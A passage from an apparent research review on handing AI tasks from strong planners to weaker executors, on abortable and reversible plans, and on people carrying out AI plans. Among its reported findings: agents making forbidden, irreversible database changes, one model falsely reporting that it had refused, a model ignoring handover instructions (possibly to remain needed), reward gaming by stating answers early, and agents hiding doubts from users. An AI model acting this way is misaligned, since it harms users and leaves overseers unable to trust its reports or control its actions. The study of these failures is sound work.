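Scores were higher, between 19.7% and 35.0%, when each model worked on its own list of hard problems. However, an average of 18.6% of the openings already contained the right answer. Given 80% of the solution, the smallest R1-Qwen model solved 43.0% of its problems, even though 46.2% of the openings included the answer, so it must sometimes have abandoned a correct answer it had been given.

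Coding scores looked much better, reaching 47.3% on the shared problems. Li and Goyal then made the models answer immediately after the opening, without further reasoning. Given 80% of the solution, the same small model was copying, and it passed 66.0% of its coding problems this way, compared with 60.8% when it could keep reasoning.

A reasoning trace is a poor substitute for a plan because it records what a model has thought so far, including dead ends, and stops partway, whereas a plan states what remains to be done. The 9.2% ceiling therefore doesn't show that weak models can't use plans. St Sauver's weak executor benefited from them, though it could already solve most of the problems. The ceiling suggests instead that the timing of a handover matters, since an executor may fail if the hardest step is still ahead, even if the earlier work is good.

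### Recovering from a misleading start

Li and Goyal paired this with a test of recoverability, a model's ability to get back on course after misleading reasoning. They cut short a model's correct reasoning on a problem it could solve, then inserted "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of its reasoning about a different question. A model that continued the inserted text would get the wrong answer.

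On problems that every model could reliably solve alone, average success fell to 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. Benchmark scores did not predict which models would recover. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

In benchmarks, a model builds on its own reasoning from start to finish, so they don't test this ability. Training evidently affects it. Li and Goyal trained small models to imitate solutions from three teachers. Those trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions did about as well as the others on benchmarks but were worse at recovering, even though all the teachers' solutions were correct. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery by 15.3 to 28.9 points and their benchmark scores by only 5.4 to 7.6. Li and Goyal's untested explanation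 is that imitation shows a model only successful reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning exposes it to failed attempts and rewards it for recovering from them.

The inserted text did the most damage at the start, where models usually restate the problem. R1-Qwen-32B recovered in 21.0% of these cases, but in 74.5% when the experimenters kept its original first paragraph. Restating the task at the top of a handover takes almost no effort, so it seems worth doing.

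The test probably makes executors look better than they are, because reasoning about a different question is easier to recognise as irrelevant than a plausible wrong strategy is. Plausible wrong strategies did more harm in St Sauver's tests.

### When a stronger start makes things worse

*Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 competition-style mathematics problems of mixed difficulty. A stronger model wrote a full solution, and a weaker one got the question and the first part of that solution. The study set the cut-off points by the stronger model's uncertainty instead of by length. A language model gives each token it writes a probability, and the study kept a running total of the logarithms of these probabilities. The 25% cut comes where the total reaches a quarter of its final value.

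| Weaker model | Stronger model | Weaker model alone | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 70B | 47.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 1B | Llama 70B | 36.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% | 60.8% |
| Llama 8B | Gemma 4B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% | 68.1% |
| Gemma 1B | Gemma 4B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% | 68.1% |

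Llama 8B did worse when given the first quarter or first half of the 70B model's reasoning than when given none. A drop of 5.6 points over 5,000 problems is very unlikely to be chance. Gemma 1B, by contrast, did better with Gemma 4B's reasoning at every cut-off.

Lu and colleagues attribute much of this to differences in reasoning style between model families. That doesn't fit well with the results for Llama 8B, which did better at every cut-off with Gemma's openings than with those from its own family. The quality of the openings may matter more. Gemma 4B solved more problems than Llama 70B, and because the experiment included wrong solutions, about two in five of the Llama 70B openings came from solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

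The format may have contributed too. Lu and colleagues placed the unfinished reasoning in the user's message, straight after the question, where a model might not treat it as work to continue. Li and Goyal's control test put correct openings inside the model's own thinking, and changing authors did almost no harm.

Keeping the wrong solutions makes this experiment more like a real handover, since an executor usually can't know in advance whether the work it inherits is right. But each model made only one attempt at each problem, and when a solution is cut off, the second model gets no information about the steps the first would have taken next.

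### Answers already in the text

If a weak model succeeds with a stronger model's reasoning, it may have learned how to proceed or merely found the answer in it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by cutting each reasoning trace into ten parts and giving weaker models the first part, then the first two, and so on. In one version the weaker model had to answer at once, and in the other it could keep reasoning.

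With the complete trace, the weaker models nearly matched the stronger ones. On AIME, a school mathematics competition with whole-number answers, the average gap was 0.17 points, although the weaker models had solved only 16% to 46% of the problems alone. Much of this improvement came from copying the answer from the trace. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first successes came at or after the point where the right answer appeared. But when they could keep reasoning, 88.1% of first successes came before that point.

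The 88.1% may include problems that a model could have solved without help. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at 494 openings that did not yet contain the answer but led a model to solve a problem it had failed without an opening. In 47.6% of these, the opening supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to split the problem into cases. In 47.4% it supplied intermediate results, and the rest were mixed or unclear. A language model assigned these labels, and a manual check of 50 agreed with 42.

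An approach is much closer to a plan than the rest of a reasoning trace is, so this is some evidence that a strong model's plan can help before that model has done the work. However, nobody gave the weaker models the approach alone. The finding is also easier to reconcile with the 9.2% ceiling because Li and Goyal chose problems on which all ten models nearly always failed, whereas AIME contains many that a weaker model can solve with a hint.

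The pattern depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 64.4% of first successes came before the answer appeared even when models had to answer at once, probably because they could often recall or guess it. On ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles, models first succeeded after seeing an average of 82.8% of the solution's entries when they had to answer at once, and 37.7% when they could continue reasoning.

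### Changing models midway through a task

Agents edit files and change settings, and the next agent has to work with the result. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Handoff Tax*, using 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They paired Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol. One model started and the other took over at one of seven points, the latest at about the median length of the first model's runs.

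The second model always inherited the edited files. What varied was how much it learned about the work so far. These are the shares of problems solved when the strong model started and the weak one finished, averaged over the seven points:

| What the weak model received | Haiku after Opus | Luna after Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it worked alone from the start) | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Edited files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
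| Files and its own summary of the history | 63.7% | 80.4% |
| Files and the strong model's summary | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Files and the full history | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Strong model worked alone throughout | 75.8% | 85.8% |

This design comes closer than the others to measuring author-dependence. With only the files, the weak model finished 14.9 points behind the strong one in the Claude pair and 10.4 points behind in the GPT pair. Adding the full history cut these gaps to 10.2 and 4.8 points. Missing information therefore accounted for roughly a third of the gap in the Claude pair and half in the GPT pair, and most of the rest is probably due to a difference in skill. The split is approximate because each model made only one run per problem in each condition.

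Handing over the files alone, the counterpart of a chess position, produced more than half of the improvement over the weak model working by itself. Without the history, however, Haiku and Opus together took an average of 79 steps instead of 58, apparently because Haiku had to rediscover what Opus had already found. Repeating a code inspection is harmless, but an executor does damage if it repeats a customer refund because it has no record of the first one.

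The strong model's summary is the closest thing to a written plan in this experiment, and it worked about as well as the full history. But the strong model was told to describe what the agent had done so that another could continue, not to decide the remaining steps. A direct test of plans would start from the same files and compare such a summary with a list of next steps.

Ganz and colleagues also had the stronger model take over from the weaker one, which resembles an executor calling the planner back. Opus solved 69.2% of problems when given the full history of Haiku's attempt and 79.2% when it started afresh. Sol solved 67.5% after Luna and 83.7% afresh. Removing the weaker model's history but keeping its files raised the results to 72.4% for Opus and 79.7% for Sol. For the Claude pair, starting again was also cheaper, at $0.90 per problem including Haiku's wasted work, compared with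 $1.61 for continuing with the full history. Anthropic's advisor tool also passes on the full history, so its advice may be worse for the same reason, although an advisor doesn't have to build on the executor's files itself. Starting again is possible only while someone can still restore the original state.

In another test, users revealed their requirements over several turns. The strong model was much less useful at the start, because the last requirement always arrived after the handover. With Claude models, a weak finisher kept 31% of the strong model's advantage, while a strong finisher kept 86%. This matches Soares's argument that a planner can't do in advance the thinking that depends on later observations.

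These scores come from running each project's tests, which don't rule out unauthorised changes.

### When the work is ready to hand over

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) handed tasks from a strong model to a weak one at points from 15% to 90% of the way through the strong model's usual run. The weak model, Qwen3.8, solved 29.2% of the DeepSWE tasks alone. When it took over from Kimi K3 at 45%, it solved 72.6%, almost matching Kimi's own 73.5%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the handover had to come later, at 60%, for Qwen3.8 to reach 67.3%, close to Sol's 68.1%.

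Early handovers did not always help. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Qwen solved 69.7% of the tasks alone. When it took over 30% of the way through Sol's runs, it solved either 64.0% or 69.7%, depending on how it received the history.

Li, Jiang and colleagues then looked at tasks that Qwen failed after one handover but completed after the next. In one, which involved fitting curves to laboratory measurements, Qwen failed when it took over at 30% because it misread the horizontal scale. By 45%, Sol had worked out the formula for converting the scale, which had been a hidden dependency, and Qwen used it to finish. In another task, GLM-5.3's file compressor still didn't work at the later handover, but GLM had traced the fault to a small part of the code. Qwen rewrote the compressor and it worked.

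From such cases they drew three signs that work is ready to hand over: a substantial draft exists, the agent has tested or inspected it, and the remaining work is narrow. Some of the changes from failure to success may have been luck, since Qwen might have succeeded on a second try from the earlier point. Even so, the signs suggest that opusplan hands over too early, because no one has tried the plan by then. The shop's planner could copy the database, run the date conversion on the copy and leave the executor a short list of the records that failed.

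Strong models were bad at deciding for themselves when to hand over. When a prompt described the signs and asked them to hand over, Kimi K3 never did so in 113 tasks and GLM-5.3 did so in 6. Sol handed over every time, but usually late, after spending about 70% of what it would have cost to finish alone. Sol and the model that took over solved 62.8% of the tasks, fewer than the 68.1% Sol solved alone. Kimi's behaviour is consistent with a planner trying to remain needed, but a model might also overlook the instruction while working on a task, and this experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

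Li, Jiang and colleagues got better results with a separate detector, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 4,000 recorded runs in which OpenAI's Codex had marked the earliest suitable handover. Across 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks, it cut costs by an average of 65.9%. In 12 of the 22 combinations, the pair did better than the strong model alone or lost less than 5% of its score. Claude Opus 5 followed by GPT-5.6 Luna solved 76.1% of the DeepSWE tasks, more than Opus alone (67.3%) or Luna alone (60.2%), so a weaker executor sometimes finishes a job better than the stronger model that started it would. At the other extreme, handing over from Sol to Qwen lowered the score from 68.1% to 60.2%.

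Agreement between executors is another possible signal for when to stop the stronger model. Cheng and colleagues simulated stopping it once several weaker models gave the same answer from the same opening. On AIME, with weaker models that had to answer immediately, stopping when two of them first agreed used about half of the reasoning but lowered accuracy by 27 points. Waiting until four had agreed twice in a row did not lower accuracy, but it used 82% of the reasoning. By then the answer had usually appeared in the text, so this rule mostly detects that the work is finished.

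### Training a planner to be interrupted

The strong models in these agent experiments had learned to finish tasks themselves. A developer could instead train a planner on what happens after someone else takes over, as Hamade and colleagues did with the attuned agent. One of their side experiments suggests that such training needs to include the weaker partner's moves. A version that learned only from Leela's moves in the mixed-team games, and not from Maia's, was a much better player, scoring 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, but a worse partner, scoring 52% in the coin game instead of 55%.

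*Beyond Correctness* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. During training, the software cuts a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and gives the first part to another model. If the second model reaches the right answer, the first earns an extra reward. The second model's result is a rough, one-trial estimate of E(s). Because the cut is random, the first model can't prepare for a handover at one fixed point.

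The results on copied answers suggest that a model could earn that reward by stating the answer early, which would help the second model pass without making the reasoning easier to continue. This shortcut wouldn't work for a task such as moving a database, where the executor has to do the remaining work. But training on such a task would take a great many trials, each with its own copy of the database.

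*Compositional RL* (2026) goes further and rewards a model only for the group's final answer. A model gets nothing for a correct contribution if its unclear explanation leads the others to distrust it, but it can get full reward for a wrong one if the group still reaches the right answer, perhaps because the mistake showed the others what to avoid. The planner thus has a reason to explain itself clearly, but the reward is a noisy measure of its own work.

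Either kind of training would fit the planner to the executors it trained with, and the chess engines' trouble with a weakened Stockfish suggests that the fit may not carry over to other executors. Both rewards also rest on the assumption that somebody will complete the task, so they give a planner no incentive to leave the work in a harmless state if nobody does.

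## Plans that can be stopped part way

Sometimes a job is left unfinished because the executor gets stuck, the money runs out, or the owner notices something wrong and stops it. It then matters what the half-finished work leaves behind.

In *Abortable plans* (2016), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a plan abortable if someone can easily switch it to having very little net effect on the world, counting both the work already done and the abort itself. In his example, an AI that has to paint a car pink starts by building tiny machines that copy themselves. A shutdown button would stop the AI, but the machines might keep copying themselves and painting. An abort button would also make all the machines, including the copies, destroy themselves, because the AI would have designed them from the start to do so on a single instruction.

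The shop's bold plan, which runs two databases side by side, has a milder version of this problem. If the owner switches off the planner on the first day, the program it wrote keeps copying changes between the databases, and the warehouse keeps shipping orders. An abortable plan would include a command that stops the program and returns the shop to the old database. The planner should write that command before it starts the program, because the planner may not be available later and the executor may not understand the program well enough to stop it safely.

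### Finishing, stopping and undoing

Whether an executor can finish a plan, stop it without making things worse, and undo what has already happened are separate matters. Each can be true when the other two are false:

| Task | Can finish | Can stop | Can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email every customer with one command | Yes | No | No |
| Merge duplicate customer records, with no backup | No | Yes | No |
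| Upgrade the server's operating system, with a full backup | No | No | Yes |

A plan to send emails can't be stopped part way if the emails go out before anyone can intervene. When the plan is to merge records that belong to the same person, an executor that can't reliably match them can't finish the job. It can stop after any record, but the records it has already merged stay merged. If the executor stops part way through a server upgrade, the server won't start, and it can't finish the upgrade because it can't write the necessary changes to the shop's software. It can still wipe the server and restore the backup.

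An abortable plan has to allow stopping at every step. It needs a way to undo its changes only where stopping would leave a lasting effect. A step that just surveys date formats needs no undo, because it changes nothing. Aborting should take little further action, so an undo that takes a week of skilled work doesn't make a plan abortable.

### Pairing each step with a compensating action

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, developed a way to back out of database jobs that last for hours or days. A database normally treats a job as all or nothing and locks the records it uses until the end, so other users have to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem split the job into shorter steps, T1 to Tn, each of which releases its records when it finishes. They call such a job a saga. The programmer pairs each step with a compensating action, so that C1 makes up for T1, C2 for T2, and so on. The system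 then guarantees one of two sequences. Either the whole job succeeds:

T1, T2, …, Tn

or it stops after some step j and the system works backwards:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

The last step needs no compensating action if the job ends as soon as that step succeeds.

Suppose a job has completed T1 and T2 and fails halfway through T3. The system then does the following:

1. It records in its log that it is abandoning the job.
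2. It reverses the unfinished part of T3, using the old values saved in the log.
3. It runs C2.
4. It runs C1.

If the system crashes while backing out, the log shows which actions remain. *SagaLLM* (2025) adapts the method to teams of language-model agents. It uses a graph of the dependencies between steps to order the compensating actions.

Compensating for a step means undoing only that step's effect. If T1 books an airline seat, its compensating step C1 should subtract one from the current number of bookings rather than restore the number from before T1, because other customers may have booked seats since.

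*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports the same danger in software that AI agents use. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased another person's later work. Merging the versions preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left a conflict unresolved when the edits overlapped.

### The shop's point of no return

The shop's plan could include these compensating actions, if the shop stays closed until the switch:

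| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| 1. Pause scheduled jobs | Restart them |
| 2. Back up the database | None needed |
| 3. Copy it to the new server | Delete the copy |
| 4. Convert the dates in the copy | Restore the original dates |
| 5. Compare row counts | None needed |
| 6. Switch the shop to the new database | Switch back and transfer any new orders |
| 7. Delete the old database | Rebuild it from the backup |

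If the conversion fails halfway through step 4, the executor can reverse the partial conversion, delete the copy, restart the jobs and reopen the shop on the old server.

A plan's point of no return is the moment after which nobody can get back to an acceptable earlier state. A good backup makes the deletion in step 7 reversible, but step 6 is more of a problem. Just after the switch, the executor can go back by changing a setting. A day later, the new database contains orders that are missing from both the old database and the backup, and the warehouse has shipped some of them. The executor may pass the point of no return without doing anything, because customers keep ordering.

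Software engineers usually advise putting actions that no later step can undo or offset at the end, as AxonOps, a vendor of database tools, does in its documentation. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, defines the pivot as the step that commits the job to going forward. It says an irreversible action should be either the pivot or a later step that the system can retry until it succeeds.

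The shop's planner could therefore delay the point of no return:

- Before step 6, staff place test orders on the new database while the shop is still closed to customers.
- For the first month after the switch, the software also saves each new order in the old database's format.
- Step 7 waits until the end of that month, and until someone has checked that the backup works by restoring it on a spare machine.

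This would let the owner return to the old database at any time in the first month, although it wouldn't bring back parcels that had already gone out.

Reordering can't do the same for the bold plan. Its irreversible actions are the shipments, which continue for the whole two days, so they can't all come last. The modest plan avoids this problem by closing the shop while the executor works.

### Effects that nobody can undo

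Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledge that some actions, such as firing a missile, may have no compensating action. For others, the compensation is only partial. Someone who regrets sending a letter can send a second one explaining the mistake, but the recipient has still read the first. Garcia-Molina and Salem add that their system does not notify other database users who saw a step's results before the step was compensated for.

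Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- Someone has a complete record of that state.
- The executor already has the authority to put it back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A leaked password fails the third condition because the owner can change it but can't undo anything someone did with it in the meantime.

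Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how well someone could reverse their effects. Of the 203 tools outside the safest class, they put 115 in the most severe one, which includes sending content to outsiders. These ratings are a rough draft. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 as harder to reverse than the draft had.

A compensating action only helps if the executor can carry it out. If C2 contains a bug, a saga can get stuck, unable to finish or back out. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having an alternative version ready or asking a programmer to fix the bug by hand. A weak executor may have nobody to ask if the planner is no longer available. Undoing a step can also be as difficult as the original work. If the shop's software hadn't saved new orders in the old format, the compensating action for step 6 would require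 the executor to write a new conversion under pressure.

Garcia-Molina and Salem's system can store the code for every later step and compensating action in the database before the main work begins. A planner could likewise write and test the undo commands before handing over the plan.

### How often agents take irreversible steps wrongly

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models a total of 2,128 times on customer-service and IT tasks and compared the database before and after each run. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, did irreversible damage on 7 of the 20 tasks. The most capable, Claude Opus 4.6, did so on one, where it made changes without the required board approval. Khurdi counts this as irreversible because resetting the record afterwards doesn't supply the missing approval. The difference between the two models fits the idea that weaker executors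 need more protection, though they also differ in their training.

Opus caused the damage in 5 of 32 runs of that task, so a single test run would miss the problem 84% of the time. A tester would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. No model did damage in every run of any task. These rates don't predict how often agents do damage in ordinary work, because Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke it.

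An executor's report may not help find the damage. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and then reported that it had refused. The shop's owner should check the database directly.

Agents may also act irreversibly on the wrong record. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search reported two matches but displayed only one. Of 36 earlier models, 23 acted on the displayed reservation in more than half of their runs. When the search displayed both reservations, only 6 models acted that often.

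The three newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, always looked up the second reservation and never acted. But when the search returned one match with no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Better judgement can't prevent this, because the executor has no reason to suspect a second record.

Executors can also wrongly undo correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that do this after being falsely told they made an error. The paper tested a gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. With GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the gate reduced this over-correction by about 72%. An abort command may need a similar check, so that one mistaken complaint doesn't make the executor discard a good migration.

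### Do checkpoints and rollback help?

Few systems offer rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved an agent's files and conversation before each decision. An agent that got stuck could return to an earlier checkpoint with a note about what had gone wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Zhuang and colleagues also restarted 50 failed runs. Agents that could rewind completed 30% of them, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue.

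Rewinding has to restore the files and the conversation to the same point. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound the conversation but left the files changed, the agent's history no longer matched its files, and success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewinding. After each failed submission, a checker described the first unmet requirement, which helped agents recognise when they were stuck. The shop's executor would not get this help if the dates were wrong but still passed the row count check.

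Poorly chosen rollbacks can lower a model's score. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared recovery methods on household, science and general-assistant tasks. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 62.9% with no recovery method, 47.7% with an older rollback method and 69.4% with a new one. The new method reviews progress before rolling back, looks for the latest checkpoint that avoids the problem, and keeps the lessons of the failed attempt. It rolled back about 0.9 times per science task, compared with 2.9 times for the older method.

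In both studies, the experimenters controlled the environments they restored. Zhuang and colleagues' system can't undo network requests or changes to outside services, and restoring a checkpoint can cause them to be repeated. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that returns to a checkpoint from before a bank transfer. The agent then retries the transfer with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a second payment.

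Agents can also repeat an action because they don't know it worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) had two small Llama models carry out 12 business procedures, such as renewing subscriptions. The models succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. When a change went through but its confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. With software that simply retried after an error, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, though this figure reflects the retry software more than the models' judgement.

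The best remedy was for servers to recognise and ignore repeated requests. When every server did this, two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered in 97.2% of cases, compared with 33.2% when only some servers did. Changes interrupted halfway were harder to repair. On four procedures where this could happen, retrying never worked, and checking what had already happened and then retrying worked in only 25.9% of cases. For each step that affects an outside service, a planner should therefore supply a fixed reference number and a way to check whether the step took effect.

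An undo option can also make an executor less careful. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier models a tool for restoring records, models that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve of the 13 acted when the search results displayed one match but gave a count of two, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. An owner who isn't told that the executor may have cancelled the wrong order has no reason to reverse the cancellation before the parcel is due.

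## People carrying out AI plans

A person can be less skilled than the planner and still know more about the setting. An employee who carries out the shop's plan may be slow at writing database commands but remember that one supplier's invoices always put the month first, so 03/04/2021 means March 4 in those records. The employee can also refuse a step that looks wrong. But people describe situations incompletely, skip work that takes too long, and sometimes follow instructions they should have questioned.

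### What people leave out

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

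The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named one after reading the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group, which worked without the models, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used one. The groups were about equally good at choosing the course of action, and chose correctly in 43% of cases overall. The models alone averaged 56.3%.

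On average, the figure falls by about 26 percentage points between the first row and the second, and by at least another 34 between the second and the third. The first drop came partly from people leaving out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message contained only some of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the person never mentioned any further symptoms. The second drop came from how people used the replies. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance.

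Some of the fault lay with the models. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with a model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Someone who tests a plan by having a model play the employee may therefore greatly overestimate how well a real employee would carry it out.

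The models date from 2024, and the participants read about symptoms rather than having them. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. But more medical knowledge would do little to change which conditions people named, because the models already had nearly all the knowledge these cases required. In the shop's case, an employee might pause only the scheduled jobs they know about and report that the jobs are off. The planner can guard against this by asking for the output of a command that lists every running job, instead of asking whether the jobs are off.

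### What people choose to act on

Business owners have to decide which advice to follow and how to follow it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a field experiment with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as food stalls, farms and car washes. The experimenters also describe it in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. From May to November 2023, a randomly chosen half of the owners could consult a GPT-4 business adviser through WhatsApp, and the other half received an online training guide.

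The adviser had no significant effect on average revenue or profit. But it made owners whose businesses were in the bottom half before the experiment do nearly 10% worse, while those in the top half may have done over 15% better. The evidence that the effect differed between the two halves is stronger than the evidence that the top half gained.

Weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. The weaker owners more often acted on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which raised costs or reduced margins without bringing in enough customers. The stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

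These owners failed at choosing which suggestions to follow, a task the planner leaves to the executor whenever it gives a list of options instead of a plan. Testing whether they could carry out each suggestion would have missed this, since anyone can cut a price. The experimenters suggest giving the adviser more information about each business so that it can drop suggestions that don't fit. The adviser could also attach a condition to each suggestion, such as "Cut the price only if you still make a profit on each sale." Nobody has shown that either change would have helped the weaker owners, and we can't tell from the experiment whether a 2026 model's advice would divide owners in the same way.

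### Work done by hand

Some plans need physical skill, which an adviser can't supply in text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone on five biology tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. One group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other had only the internet.

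The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even this narrowly missed statistical significance.

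So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further, with a higher completion rate than the other group at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that tacit knowledge is easier to show than to write down.

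A later analysis attributes some of the failures to the models' advice rather than to people's hands-on skill. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one task. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 56 were originally counted as requesting the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. However, many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a workable combination of materials and method in their final attempt.

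Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were following an approach that could not have worked, and 17 failed despite a workable one. In St Sauver's arithmetic tests, by contrast, the executor made far more errors than the planner. The laboratory figures are less clear, because those 31 people might also have failed at the bench with a sound approach, and some of them may have chosen the wrong approach themselves. But the transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a new trial might show a larger benefit.

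Models already help novices a lot with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of four benchmarks, they beat experts who had only the internet. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, as in Bean and colleagues' study.

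### Skilled staff and AI-proposed experiments

Trained scientists should be better than novices at spotting bad advice. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 experienced researchers in language technology one research idea each to carry out, without revealing whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written it. The participants spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Other experts then scored the results, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

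Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. After execution, the scores were 3.4 and 4.0. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure used in both rounds of review. The experiment shows that experts overrated the AI's ideas before they were tried, and people who approve plans by reading them could make the same mistake. It doesn't show that the AI's ideas were worse than the human ones, because the difference in final scores is not significant when each idea counts once.

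The rules of the experiment allowed participants to change details such as the choice of test data but not the proposed method. This kept the comparison fair but removed much of a skilled executor's value, since a scientist who sees a method failing would normally change it. Six of the 24 AI ideas called for people to judge the results, and participants replaced those people with automatic scoring to save time and money. They made no such change to the human ideas. One reviewer then criticised a project for having no human judgements. Leaving out these six projects did not change the main finding, though participants also spent less time on AI ideas (94 hours) than on human ideas (113 hours).

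Most other evidence about skilled staff comes from individual cases. In *Medical school lab scientists get a new partner*, the Association of American Medical Colleges reports that researchers at medical schools use custom-built AI agents to help design experiments. Si and colleagues cite two 2025 projects in which AI systems proposed drug treatments and scientists tested them in the laboratory. Each project tested only one or two of the AI's ideas, too few for any statistical conclusion.

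A successful case shows that skilled people can carry out an AI's proposal and get a good result at least once. It can't show how often that happens unless the scientists also report the proposals they rejected and those that failed. It also can't show that the AI made the difference, because the same scientists might have done as well with their own idea. And an experienced scientist may correct a faulty step out of habit without reporting it, so the plan gets credit for the scientist's correction. To separate the plan's contribution from the scientists', the staff would have to log every departure from the plan, and a comparison group would have to carry out proposals written by people. More generally, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific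 research but not lab experiments*.

### Shops with an AI manager

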